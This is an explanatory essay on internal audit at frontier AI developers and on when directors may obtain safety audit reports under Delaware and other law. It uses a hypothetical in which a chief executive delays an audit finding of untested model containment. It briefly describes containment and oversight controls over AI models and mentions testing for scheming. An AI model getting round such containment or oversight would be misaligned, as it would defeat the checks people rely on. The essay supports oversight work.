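# Board and committee access to internal audit reports at AI developers

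## Internal audit, governing boards and safety audits at AI developers

Internal audit is a company function that checks whether risk management and controls work, and that reports to the board, not only to executives. The board consists of the directors who legally govern a company or nonprofit and oversee its executives. Boards usually delegate parts of this work to committees, which are smaller groups of directors with a set task, such as audit or safety. Internal audit dates back to the 1930s, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, call it standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. It is much less established at AI developers. The most important internal audit there is the safety audit, which examines the controls against severe harm from AI models. These controls include testing, containment,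 monitoring and release decisions.

Suppose the internal auditors at a developer review the containment of a new model, which consists of the isolated machines, blocked network routes and permission limits meant to keep the model from reaching outside systems during testing. The design documents describe these controls in detail, but the auditors find no record that anyone tried to break them, and the engineers confirm that nobody did. The head of internal audit drafts a report. The chief executive agrees with the draft but asks to wait three weeks before sending it to the directors, so that the engineers can run the missing test and fix whatever fails. The directors would then learn of the problem and its solution together. May the chief executive delay the report?

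An executive may ask for this delay in good faith. Auditors ordinarily show a draft to the managers whose work they checked, who need time to correct errors and commit to a repair. But the directors may have to approve a release during those three weeks. They would also not learn the more worrying part of the finding, that a control existed only on paper and nobody inside the company noticed. Other controls may be in the same state, and fixing the containment would not fix them. It therefore matters who decides how long the delay lasts, which depends on whom the auditors work for.

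### What internal audit is and what it is not

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit" in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). In loose usage, it means any audit by a company's own staff. In corporate governance, it means a specific function, organisationally independent of senior management, that evaluates risk management and gives the board independent assurance about it (an evidence-backed statement that the controls work). A developer whose researchers attack their own model to find its weaknesses could truthfully claim an internal audit in the loose sense and still have nobody who reports to the directors, so a director who hears the term should ask which meaning is intended.

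Other groups check models or companies, but none does quite the same job as internal audit. Safety teams build the containment, run it or write the rules for it, so they know it best but are poorly placed to certify it. Model evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software vulnerability. An auditor checks whether staff picked the right evaluations, ran them properly and acted on the results. A sound evaluation could show that a model can attack a network even if nobody had tested the barriers between the model and the network.

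Financial auditors, such as KPMG and EY, compare a company's financial statements with an accounting standard, so untested containment would ordinarily fall outside their work. A developer may also let an outside assessor, an independent organisation, examine its models or safety controls. For example, METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research tests them for scheming and deception. Gomez and colleagues observed in December 2025 that such assessments, and the security certificates that developers obtain, covered narrow technical claims. They saw little evidence that anyone was assuring company-wide governance or checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. An outside assessor is more independent than any employee can be but sees only what the developer agrees to show, whereas internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to the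 company's information.

### The three lines model

The usual way to describe these roles is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line consists of the people who make and deliver the product and have the main responsibility for managing its risks. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance or security who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business and gives the board assurance about everyone else's work. Outside assessors and regulators are not part of the three lines.

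In the containment case, the engineers who operate the test environment are the first line. If a central risk team required a containment test for every environment and should have noticed that one was missing, that team is the second line. The auditors then have two failures to report, the engineers' omission of the test and the risk team's failure to catch it. A chief executive who describes the problem as a missing test leaves out the risk team's failure.

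These lines are not always separate at AI developers. A safety researcher may design a safeguard and also sit on the panel that judges it adequate, which puts one person in both the first and the second line. Schuett notes that the three lines model has critics, but that most listed companies have adopted it and it is especially popular in finance. Its main use for directors is to help them quickly check whether whoever wrote a safety report built the control, supervised it or checked it from outside.

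### Two reporting lines and one client

The head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive in the profession's standards, usually has two reporting lines. The administrative line runs to an executive, often the chief executive, and covers day-to-day matters such as expenses, leave and office systems. The functional line covers decisions about the auditor's plan, budget, pay and dismissal. This line has to run to the board or its audit committee for the auditor to be independent of management.

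If both reporting lines lead to the chief executive, a head of audit who refuses the three weeks knows that the chief executive sets her bonus and can remove the follow-up audit from next year's plan. This puts pressure on her even if nobody makes a threat. If the functional line runs to the committee, the chief executive can still ask but cannot penalise her for refusing, and she can answer that the committee sets the timetable. Organisation charts are weak evidence of who controls the head of audit. Who last approved her pay and who has the power to dismiss her are better evidence.

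The arrangement exists because the board is the auditor's client. Schuett explains the arrangement in terms of a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace senior executives, but the non-executive directors work part-time and depend on information from the executives, who may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. Internal audit gives directors a second source of information. A chief risk officer, where a company has one, reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports how far the directors can trust those figures.

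On this view, the chief executive in the containment case is asking to edit what the client is told about the chief executive's own performance. That is a reason to refuse an open-ended period for eliminating the finding, but not a short period for correcting facts.

### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett applies this reasoning to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Their risks are unusually hard to assess because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, there is little historical data, and measurement methods are new. Some of the methods in use will therefore be wrong. From public information, he could find no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function, or any other function for checking whether its risk management worked. He acknowledged that some might have had one privately or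 under another name. He was writing before the stock market listings of 2026, so his observation describes an earlier period, but his reasoning does not depend on it.

He expects auditors to help with three problems. First, some practices may not work, and auditors could find them. Second, developers may not test for some capabilities, and the people who run evaluations during training often built the model and want to release it. Third, some developers' safety frameworks commit them to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be extremely costly, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. Auditors could sit in on the discussions where that judgment is made, interview staff and read the documents.

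Directors would also be better informed. To show why this matters, Schuett cites OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several directors then had to resign after an outcry. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett treats those reports with caution and concedes that nobody can tell what an internal audit function would have changed. Finally, internal audit could receive concerns from staff who fear retaliation and pass them to the board, though he admits that this is not a typical role for it.

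Schuett also describes three limits of internal audit. First, it can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the developer, but executives racing competitors will see it as a drawback. Second, senior managers can gain informal control over an audit team even if it is formally independent, so he wants outside assessors as well. Third, the benefits depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both auditing and AI.

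Capture is the limit that matters most for a director trying to see bad news. A developer can fix the skills shortage by hiring and training, and it can plan for delay. Capture is harder to spot because a captured audit function still produces reports. From the inside, a mild case would look like the chief executive's request for three weeks. Schuett also cites a concern from research on external audit that being seen to be audited may improve an organisation's legitimacy more than the audit improves its conduct.

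The evidence for Schuett's case comes almost entirely from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Those are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett leaves empirical work on AI developers until one of them has an internal audit function to study, and he does not think society should rely on voluntary adoption in the meantime.

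Gomez and colleagues address the practical question he left open of how to set up such a function. They distinguish audits of the model itself, audits of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and audits of governance (who may approve a release, and how concerns reach the board). Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, as attackers find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay current longest. A systems audit would cover the missing containment test, and a governance audit would cover what happens to the report afterwards, so a developer that audits only its models would miss both.

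Audits are also hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a yearly audit would span about three releases, and a three-week delay would take up almost a fifth of the time between two releases. Giving an auditor access to code, logs and evaluation results also adds one more person through whom they could leak. Gomez and colleagues find it most flexible to pair an internal head of audit with outside specialists, who get tiered access to sensitive material.

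### Legal form and listing of seven developers

The rules that protect a director's access to internal audit reports depend partly on the type of company. The company law of the state where a developer is incorporated governs its directors. A stock market listing adds securities law and the exchange's rules. Some developers also have a separate organisation above the board with the power to choose directors.

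| Developer | Legal entity | Place of incorporation | Listed or private, December 2026 | Body above the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation* | Delaware* | Private | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors* |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC, a public benefit corporation | Delaware | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of seven directors |
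| Google | Alphabet Inc., the parent of Google LLC* | Delaware* | Listed on Nasdaq* | None* |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc.* | Delaware* | Listed on Nasdaq* | None* |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Corporation* | Washington State* | Listed on Nasdaq* | None* |
| Nvidia | NVIDIA Corporation* | Delaware* | Listed on Nasdaq* | None* |
| SpaceX/xAI | Space Exploration Technologies Corp., which merged with xAI in February 2026 | Texas | Listed since June 2026 | None |

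Entries marked with an asterisk describe the position at the end of 2025. Readers should check them against the company's latest annual report or charter before relying on them.

The rows for Anthropic and SpaceX would have looked quite different a year earlier. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this duty and the trust's power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. OpenAI is still private and has delayed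 its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

xAI reached the stock market inside another company. Tech Times' *SpaceX Files for the Largest IPO Ever* (2026) dates its all-stock merger with SpaceX to February, and SpaceX went public in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) recounts. No trust or foundation sits above the SpaceX board, but one shareholder can outvote all the others: before the listing, Fox Business' *SpaceX moves to launch highly anticipated IPO* (2026) gave Elon Musk's share of the votes as 85.1%. SpaceX also left Delaware for Texas in 2024. According to DT Next's *Musk likely to merge SpaceX and Tesla into $4 trillion tech conglomerate*, shareholders in Texas need at least 3% of a company's stock to file a lawsuit, where in Delaware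 any aggrieved shareholder can go to court. If outsiders can seldom sue, more rests on what the directors themselves get to see. This row may not last either, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that relays the Financial Times, described merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla in late November.

The head of internal audit at a company like Anthropic or OpenAI would report to the company's directors, even though another body sits above the board. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation would learn of untested containment measures only if someone passed them the audit report or their own governing documents entitled them to it.

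## When executives may refuse a director who asks for an audit report

Directors are in a much stronger position than Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation. In a Delaware company, executives can almost never lawfully refuse a director who asks for an internal audit report. The company would have to prove that the director wants it for an improper purpose, or show that one of three exceptions applies: the director agreed to a limit beforehand, the board openly set up a committee without that director, or the director and the company have become open adversaries. An executive cannot create any of these exceptions alone. Wanting to fix the problem first, as the chief executive does in the containment case, is not one of the permitted grounds for refusal.

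The right is slow to enforce, though. One director waited four months for a ruling. How a court would treat a safety audit is also somewhat uncertain, because the leading cases concern a hotel company's refinancing, a broadcaster's fight with its controlling shareholder and a group of dental practices. The principles are general and very probably apply to safety audits, but a company's lawyers would look for differences.

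### The director's right in Delaware

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets any director inspect the company's books, records and "other corporate records" for a reason related to serving as a director. The director doesn't need a board vote or a seat on the audit committee. A director deciding how to vote on a model's release clearly has such a reason to read an audit of that model's containment.

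In *Jose Mellado, D.M.D. v. ACPDO Parent Inc* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, said that a director seeking records ordinarily has to show only that he is a director, that he demanded the records and that the company refused. The company must then prove that his purpose is more likely than not improper. The court can order inspection "summarily", in a shortened proceeding about the records alone, and it can attach conditions.

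Mellado, a dentist, had brought a private equity firm into the practices he ran with his wife. He lost his job as chief executive of the management company in 2022 but stayed on the parent company's board. Two other directors then formed a restructuring committee without telling him, and he learned of it the night before a board meeting on its proposals. When he demanded records, the company argued that his real aim was to help a state investigation into its billing and win his own lawsuits. The magistrate found that he did want to help the investigation and, to a lesser degree, his lawsuits, but that his main purpose was to do his job as a director. She recommended that he get the minutes, committee papers and financial records, even though she had shifted the burden of proof to him as a penalty for withholding evidence.

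If a director has criticised an AI developer in public or spoken to a regulator, the company will probably call their demand for an audit report a pretext. Mellado's case suggests that mixed motives reduce what a director gets to see but do not end the right of access. Delaware judges disagree about whether the main purpose must be proper or any proper purpose is enough. They do refuse some directors outright, as in Schoon v. Troy Corp. (2006), where the court found an improper purpose because the director represented a shareholder that wanted to sell its shares and would pay him a percentage of the price.

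Mellado lost on his broadest requests, which would have covered nearly every message between two fellow directors about the company over almost two years. The magistrate thought he was fishing for material to use elsewhere. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* similarly concludes from Chammas v. NavLink (2016) that a director should ask for what he needs rather than for "all communications". The court in that case distinguished corporate records from everyday exchanges about ordinary business. A request for one named audit report, its annexes and management's response is much easier to defend.

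Delaware judges often describe a director's right to information as one of equality, meaning that a company cannot choose which directors get which information. That helps a director whose colleagues already have the audit report, but it helps less if the chief executive has kept it from the whole board. In a December 2023 letter, the Delaware Court of Chancery said that Mellado, a director, could not demand papers that his two colleagues had received as officers of the company. A chief executive with a board seat could similarly argue that she received the audit report as an executive. The director should therefore rely first on the statute, which covers corporate records in general and not just board papers, and raise equality second.

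### The 2025 amendments

Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (*DE SB21*) narrowed shareholders' inspection rights in 2025. It limited "books and records" to a fixed list that includes the charter and bylaws, minutes, annual financial statements, and papers that the board or a committee received in connection with its actions. A shareholder who wants anything else must usually show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the specific record is necessary.

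An audit report that executives kept from the board would normally fall outside that definition, because the board never received it. If the same definition limited directors, executives could prevent them from inspecting a report by not sending it to them. The legislature avoided this by rewording section 220(d) so that directors can examine "other corporate records" in addition to the defined books and records, and by confining the new limits on court orders to cases that stockholders bring. The bill's official synopsis also describes the section 220 changes as changes for stockholders. Directors therefore lost no inspection rights under the text of the amendments. The amendments do not affect demands made on or before 17 February 2025.

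A shareholder may be able to inspect a report that the board received before it made a decision, but will rarely get one that went no further than the chief executive. Executives who fear lawsuits therefore have a reason to keep bad news out of board papers. That fear may explain why an executive refuses to give a director a report, but it is not a valid ground for refusing.

### Directors of a nonprofit parent

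The OpenAI Foundation is a nonstock corporation, so it has no shares. Section 114 of the Delaware Code applies most of the state's corporation law to such bodies and treats the members of their governing body as directors. The exceptions listed in section 114 do not include section 220, so a director of the foundation has the same right to its records as a director of an ordinary company has to that company's.

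A director's right to see an audit report can depend on which corporation the report belongs to. A safety audit of OpenAI's models would normally belong to OpenAI Group PBC, which is a separate corporation from the OpenAI Foundation. Someone who sits on both boards can demand the audit as a director of the company. Someone who sits only on the foundation's board would have to find a copy in the foundation's files or persuade the foundation to use its own rights against the company. Section 220 lets stockholders inspect some records of subsidiaries but does not expressly give directors the same right. Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company, so section 220(d) does not give them a right to inspect its records.

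### Privilege and the three exceptions

Legal privilege is a poor reason for an executive to refuse a director an audit report, even if lawyers commissioned the report. Privilege keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and client out of others' hands, and it is a serious obstacle for outsiders. But the privilege belongs to the company, and in Delaware all the directors count as joint clients of the company's lawyers because they are all responsible for managing the company. Joint clients cannot use the privilege against each other.

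The leading decision is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (2013). Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder. In March 2013, the shareholder announced that it would nominate rival candidates for the board. Kalisman's fellow directors then worked in secret on a deal to transfer a Miami hotel to investors controlled by another director. When Kalisman asked, he was told that nothing was being planned. On 29 March he received eleven documents, totaling hundreds of pages, for a board meeting the next day, and the other directors approved the deal over his objection. He sued, and the company claimed privilege against him.

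The judge, J. Travis Laster, rejected that claim for everything before the meetings of 30 March. The company had cited rulings from federal courts in New York and Nebraska that let a board majority use the privilege against a fellow director, but Laster said they did not reflect Delaware law. He also set out the three exceptions. If a director's dispute ends up in another court, that court may not follow Laster's ruling.

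A prior agreement is the least tested ground for refusal. An investor might agree, when it buys its stake, that the director it nominates will not see certain records. The National Law Review advises investors to consider such agreements before their nominees join the board. Nobody in Kalisman's case claimed to have one, and Laster left open how far a director can sign away access to information he needs to do his duty. An agreement that kept a director from seeing any safety audit could be challenged on that ground. A confidentiality policy that executives write after a director requests a report is not a prior agreement.

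Under the committee exception, the board appoints a committee of some of its members to handle a matter, such as an investigation, and the committee hires its own lawyers. Its communications with those lawyers are then privileged against the other directors, at least as far as its work requires. The board has to act openly, and Wachtell Lipton's *Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance for Dealing with Dissident Directors* (2013) stresses that the excluded directors must know about the committee and that the board needs a proper record of why it formed one. In the Morgans case, the protection began only when the other members of an existing committee voted, in front of Kalisman, to form a subcommittee without him. Laster did not decide whether such a committee must update the other directors, or whether it can withhold its papers from them after its work ends.

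The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the exception in *In re CBS Corporation Litigation* (2018). National Amusements, through which the Redstone family controlled CBS, was in litigation with CBS and eleven directors who were independent of National Amusements. Directors on the family's side wanted privileged communications going back to 2005, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Information Rights of Conflicted Directors*. Chancellor Andre Bouchard held that they were joint clients of CBS's lawyers unless the company had used "appropriate governance procedures" to put them on notice that they were not. The special committees that CBS formed in 2016 and 2018 met that standard, according to the Forum's *Lessons Learned from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part VI* (2018). The family's directors therefore won most of what they sought from the company's lawyers, but not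 the committees' communications with their own lawyers.

The exception protects a committee's dealings with its lawyers. It should not make an existing audit report secret, although no ruling here settles that for internal audits. Only the board can appoint a board committee, so a chief executive does not meet the exception by announcing that "a working group with counsel" is handling the findings.

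The third ground for refusal is open adversity. A board can withhold privileged material once relations have broken down so far that the director can no longer reasonably think of himself as a client of the board's lawyers. Disagreement or suspicion is not enough. In the Morgans case, Laster ruled that adversity began on 30 March. Tension had been rising for some time, but he refused to set an earlier date because the other directors had hidden their plans and misled Kalisman. The adversity covered only the deal and the matters in the lawsuit, so Kalisman kept his access to privileged advice on everything else.

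A company also cannot refuse because its executives fear a leak. Delaware judges presume that directors act in good faith, and the company can sue a director who misuses what he learns. Laster accepted that concrete evidence of planned misuse might justify a refusal.

### California, Texas, the United Kingdom and Germany

This part describes the law as of the end of 2025, and a director should check for later changes before relying on it.

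Section 1602 of California's Corporations Code gives every director an "absolute right" to inspect and copy company records at any reasonable time, and it does not mention purpose. The state's courts have limited this right. In Tritek Telecom v. Superior Court (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a director suing his company could not use the right to read privileged documents the company had produced to defend itself. But in Fowler v. Golden Pacific Bancorp (2022), it held that a director does not lose the right merely because he or she might use the records against the company, even if the two are already in litigation. A director who sues over a safety audit could therefore be refused the company's privileged defence documents but should still get the audit.

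By its terms, the California section also covers directors of out-of-state corporations that have their main executive office in California, which would include OpenAI and Anthropic. But in Juul Labs v. Grove (2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a stockholder of a Delaware company could not use California's inspection law, because such rights belong to the company's internal affairs. A company would surely make the same argument against a director. A director loses nothing by citing both statutes in a demand, but the Delaware right is safer to rely on.

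SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Section 3.152 of the Texas Business Organizations Code lets a director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's service. The main difference from Delaware law is that the director has to show the proper purpose, whereas in Delaware the company has to disprove it. A Texas court may also award the director legal fees. The 3% shareholding requirement that DT Next describes applies to shareholders' suits, not to a director's own claim to see records. Delaware's rulings on privilege do not bind Texas judges, so a SpaceX director can be less sure of access to a report that lawyers commissioned. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation, so its directors' rights have to be checked separately.

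In the United Kingdom, company law lets directors inspect the accounting records at any time. A safety audit is not an accounting record, so a director would rely on the common-law right to inspect company documents to carry out their duties. English courts generally presume a proper purpose under that right too, and refuse inspection if the company shows that the director intends to harm it.

Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a separate supervisory board that oversees it. Since 2021, each member of the audit committee at a listed company or other company of public interest can put questions, through the committee's chair, directly to the heads of the departments whose work the committee oversees, including internal audit. The chair must pass the answer to every member of the committee, and the management board must be told of the request without delay.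 None of the seven developers is German, but the rule addresses a problem that Delaware's statute leaves open. A right to records is of little use to a director who does not know that a report exists, and questioning the head of audit can reveal it.

### One report, three directors

Suppose the developer in the containment case is a Delaware company. According to the audit report, nobody tested the containment and the central risk team failed to notice. The company's lawyers have added a memo on whether the lapse broke any law. Three directors ask for both documents. Moreau is independent. Dyer is also the chief risk officer, and his team is criticised in the report. Tanaka is a partner at an investment fund that owns part of this developer and part of a rival.

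Moreau may see everything. She has a sufficient purpose because she has to vote on the release, and she is a joint client of the lawyers who wrote the memo. The chief executive's wish for three more weeks is not a ground for refusing her. Neither is the report's draft status, since section 220(d) has no exception for drafts. She can accept a copy marked "draft" on every page and allow for errors.

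As things stand, Dyer may also see both documents. Criticism of a director does not make him an adversary of the company, and he has probably already seen the draft as the manager responsible. The auditors' interview notes are a harder case, because he could learn from them which of his own staff spoke against him. If he demanded the notes, the company could argue that he wanted the names rather than the facts, or ask the court to allow inspection only with the names removed.

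Dyer's position changes if the board decides to investigate him. The board could appoint a committee of Moreau and other outside directors, tell Dyer it has done so and let the committee hire its own law firm. He could not then see that firm's advice to the committee. He would keep the audit report, and the company could hardly claim privilege over the earlier memo, because its lawyers wrote it while he was still their client. The chief executive could not get the same result by privately deciding that Dyer had a conflict and leaving him off the email.

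Tanaka is the director executives would most like to refuse, and they have the best reasons to refuse her, because a description of how the containment works and where it is weak would be useful to the rival. But neither her link to the fund nor the fear that she will talk ends her right to the report. To refuse her, the company would need an agreement that she or the fund signed earlier, or real evidence that she will share the report, such as an email in which she promises the rival a copy.

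Whether she may then share the report with a shareholder she represents is less clear. Laster wrote in the Morgans case that a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director who sits on the board as its recognised representative. *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors*, an article he later published with the Delaware lawyer Zeberkiewicz, treats such sharing as unsettled. In *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs Inc*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, the company conceded that its director could inspect the records but disputed whether he could pass them to a shareholder that owned half of the company.

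The company would do better to bargain over how Tanaka uses the report than over whether she sees it. Kalisman offered not to show some documents to his own investment firm, which removed one of the company's objections. Tanaka could promise in writing to share nothing with the fund or the rival. She needs to know that nobody tested the containment, but she has much less need of the network diagrams. The company's rules on hazardous technical material should specify in advance who may read those diagrams and where.

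### What a refused director can do

A director who wants to inspect an audit report has to act while still in office. Morris James' *Books and Records* reports that the court in King v. DAG (2013) held that a former director loses any right to inspect that came with the position. A director whom the shareholders can remove at the next meeting can therefore count on that right only until then.

1. **Write a demand.** It should name the report by title and date, give the purpose in a sentence ("to decide how to vote on the release on 12 May"), offer confidentiality and set a deadline. The director should sign it personally, since Mellado's company objected that his demand came from a lawyer. Section 220 gives the company five business days to answer a stockholder but sets no period for directors, so the letter should state that silence after five business days will count as a refusal. Mellado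 had a reply in a week. The company offered minutes, committee papers and financial records, on condition that he never use them in any legal proceeding without its consent.

2. **Ask the people who have the report.** This can happen on the same day. Laster and Zeberkiewicz count the chance to consult officers and employees among a director's core rights, so the director can call the head of internal audit and need not go through the chief executive. The chair of the audit committee can also ask for the report in the committee's name, which is harder to refuse. If this works, it takes a few days.

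3. **Object before the board votes.** The director should ask for a postponement and have the minutes record both the request and the missing report. This takes one meeting. Kalisman and Mellado were both outvoted, but their objections helped them in court.

4. **Make the company name its exception.** If it claims privilege, the director should ask which of the three exceptions it relies on, since what date, and for a list of the documents withheld. The magistrate told Mellado's company to produce such a list. A company that had no committee or agreement when it refused will struggle to answer. A week is a reasonable time to allow.

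5. **Sue for the records.** Mellado filed 12 days after his demand. His trial came after 116 days and the magistrate's report after 123, and each side then had three business days to object. His case was slow partly because he asked for thirteen categories of documents and fought over evidence, so a demand for one report should go faster. It could still take months.

6. **Challenge the decision instead, if it will come first.** Mellado had also sued to stop a share issue that the board approved without giving him enough information. He had a limited restraining order in 16 days and the first documents a week later. Kalisman filed his motion on privilege on 15 April 2013 and had the ruling on 17 April, two weeks into his lawsuit. In May the court blocked the hotel deal, partly because the directors had received too little notice.

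The last route is the fastest, but the director has to prove more. Mellado had to show harm that money could not later repair, and he could point to the loss of part of his stake. A director trying to delay a model's release would have to persuade a judge that voting without the audit report does comparable harm, and none of these cases sets a precedent for that. The test in a suit for records is much easier to meet, but the suit takes longer. Mellado's four months are longer than the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues give as the usual gap between major releases, and a chief executive who wants only three weeks can be finished before the court has set a trial date.

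## What officers and internal auditors must tell the board without being asked

A director can sue for an audit report only if she knows it exists. In the containment case, the head of internal audit has sent the draft to the chief executive, and no director has any reason to ask for it, so someone inside the company has to volunteer it.

No general rule in the United States requires a developer's staff to send every safety audit to the board. Delaware law probably obliges senior executives to pass on serious warnings, but courts will hold them liable only for bad faith. Securities law requires them to tell the audit committee about weak controls over financial reporting, but those controls would not normally include the containment of a model. The head of internal audit has the clearest duty, under professional standards that no general law enforces. Directors risk liability if they never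 set up a way for safety problems to reach them.

### How bad news fails to arrive

Jennifer O'Hare's *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors* (2018) describes how outside directors get most of their information about the company from a "board book", which officers (the company's senior executives) assemble before each meeting. It typically runs to 200 or 300 pages and focuses heavily on financial results. The chief executive usually reviews it before directors receive it and so decides what to leave out. The board of a large public company typically meets eight times a year, or about every six weeks, so a three-week delay in telling the board something can fall between two meetings, and no director would notice a gap.

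O'Hare gives several reasons besides fraud why officers stay silent. Well-meaning officers put off bad news in the hope that things will improve, much as the chief executive does in the containment case. Some chief executives see the board as an obstacle. Officers below them rarely meet directors and fear losing their jobs if they bypass the chief executive. Others may not know they have a duty to report. In one study she cites, more than 42% of responding public companies gave senior officers no legal advice about their duties as officers.

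O'Hare also claims that officers may have no clear legal duty to inform the board. Delaware's corporation statute does not impose one. One of its provisions protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, and two leading experts inferred from this that officers must supply those reports. O'Hare disagrees because the same provision protects reliance on outside law firms and banks, and nobody thinks it obliges those firms to volunteer information.

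The other possible source of a duty to speak is fiduciary duty, the duty of care and loyalty that directors and officers owe the company. Delaware judges have held people liable for silence when they were trading with their own company, taking its business opportunities, or hiding a fraud they took part in or knew about. O'Hare finds that directors have no broader duty to tell one another everything. In Gantler v. Stephens (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court held that officers owe the same duties as directors, so she concludes that officers have no broader duty either. A chief executive who holds back an embarrassing audit report while engineers fix the problem does not clearly fit any of those cases.

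Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, would help the directors more. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this law to officers in a 2016 case about Yahoo, but O'Hare thought later judges might well revisit that ruling.

### O'Hare's bylaw

She proposes that companies write the duty into their bylaws, the internal rules that bind directors, officers and shareholders. The chief executive and chief financial officer would have to tell the directors promptly whatever they need to know to run the company and meet their legal duties. "Promptly" means as soon as reasonably practicable after the officer realises that the board needs the information. She rejected "immediately" because an officer may have an emergency to deal with first. She also left out the word "material" because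 it would give officers an excuse to withhold information.

The main advantage is that a claimant would only have to prove that the officer broke the rule, without showing disloyalty, because bylaws work like a contract. O'Hare also argues that shareholders could sue in their own right, which is easier than suing on the company's behalf. She argues this by analogy, since no Delaware court had decided the point.

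She read the bylaws of the fifty largest companies in the United States and found that very few had anything similar. Wells Fargo and Valero required the chief executive to keep the board broadly informed, and five others had a limited version of this requirement. Alphabet, Microsoft and Boeing had no such requirement.

The bylaw has a serious gap for safety audits because it leaves the chief executive to judge what the board needs and does not cover the head of internal audit. O'Hare deliberately excludes other officers because she expects that most would be too afraid to comply and that the rest would send directors too many duplicate messages. That reasoning makes sense for a head of sales, but much less for a head of internal audit, whose job is to report to directors. In the containment case, the bylaw would work well if the board had to vote on a release within the three weeks, because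 the directors would plainly need the finding. Without a vote, the chief executive could argue that the directors can manage the company perfectly well without the finding until the repair is done.

### The McDonald's ruling

Five years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery filled part of the gap by ruling that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including coordinated complaints to a federal agency and a walkout in thirty cities, and had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors have a duty of oversight. The judge, J. Travis Laster, who also decided the Morgans case, rejected that argument.

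Laster reasoned that officers are far better placed than directors to spot trouble, because officers are there every day and directors meet only a handful of times a year. An officer must therefore make a good-faith effort to collect information about his own area, and must either deal with red flags or report them upward. Laster defined a red flag as information that is material to the officer's duties or that a senior officer or the board would want. A report that nobody tested a model's containment would very probably meet that definition.

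He discussed one precedent, the 2005 Tower Air case, that is much closer to a safety audit than harassment is. An airline's safety director had allegedly told its officers about poor maintenance and missing repair records, and they did nothing. A federal appeals court let the claim against the officers proceed because lives were at stake. But the court was "less sure" that failing to tell the directors was wrongful in itself, and it left that question open.

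The McDonald's ruling does not settle the containment case for the directors. Reporting "upward" can mean telling a more senior officer, so a chief risk officer who tells the chief executive has probably done his duty. The chief executive has only the board above him, but he could say he is dealing with the problem by ordering the missing test. That answer would be weak if a release vote were near. Laster also relied on agency law, under which officers must disclose facts if they should know that those facts may affect their principals' decisions.

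Liability is even harder to establish. A shareholder has to show that the officer consciously ignored the warning, and that his failure to act was sustained, systematic or striking enough to count as bad faith. A three-week delay while engineers worked on a repair would rarely qualify, though hiding the report until the directors had approved the release might.

The ruling is also a weak precedent. Laster acknowledged that no Delaware court had explicitly recognised the duty before, and the court dismissed the lawsuit in March 2023 (Simpson Thacher, 2023). According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's order, the claim against Fairhurst failed because the shareholders had neither asked the board to sue him nor shown that asking would be futile. That December, another judge of the same court dismissed the scooter maker Segway's oversight claim against its former president, in a short opinion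 that The D&O Diary reads as stressing the high bar for such claims. A board can dismiss an officer for silence without meeting that standard, but it first has to find out that he withheld something.

### The board's own duty to be informed

Directors have their own duty, named after the 1996 Caremark case, to try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information. According to Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board's Response to Red Flags*, directors can breach this duty in two ways, by setting up no reporting system or by having one and consciously ignoring the information it provides. Both count as disloyalty. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so directors may have to pay with their own money.

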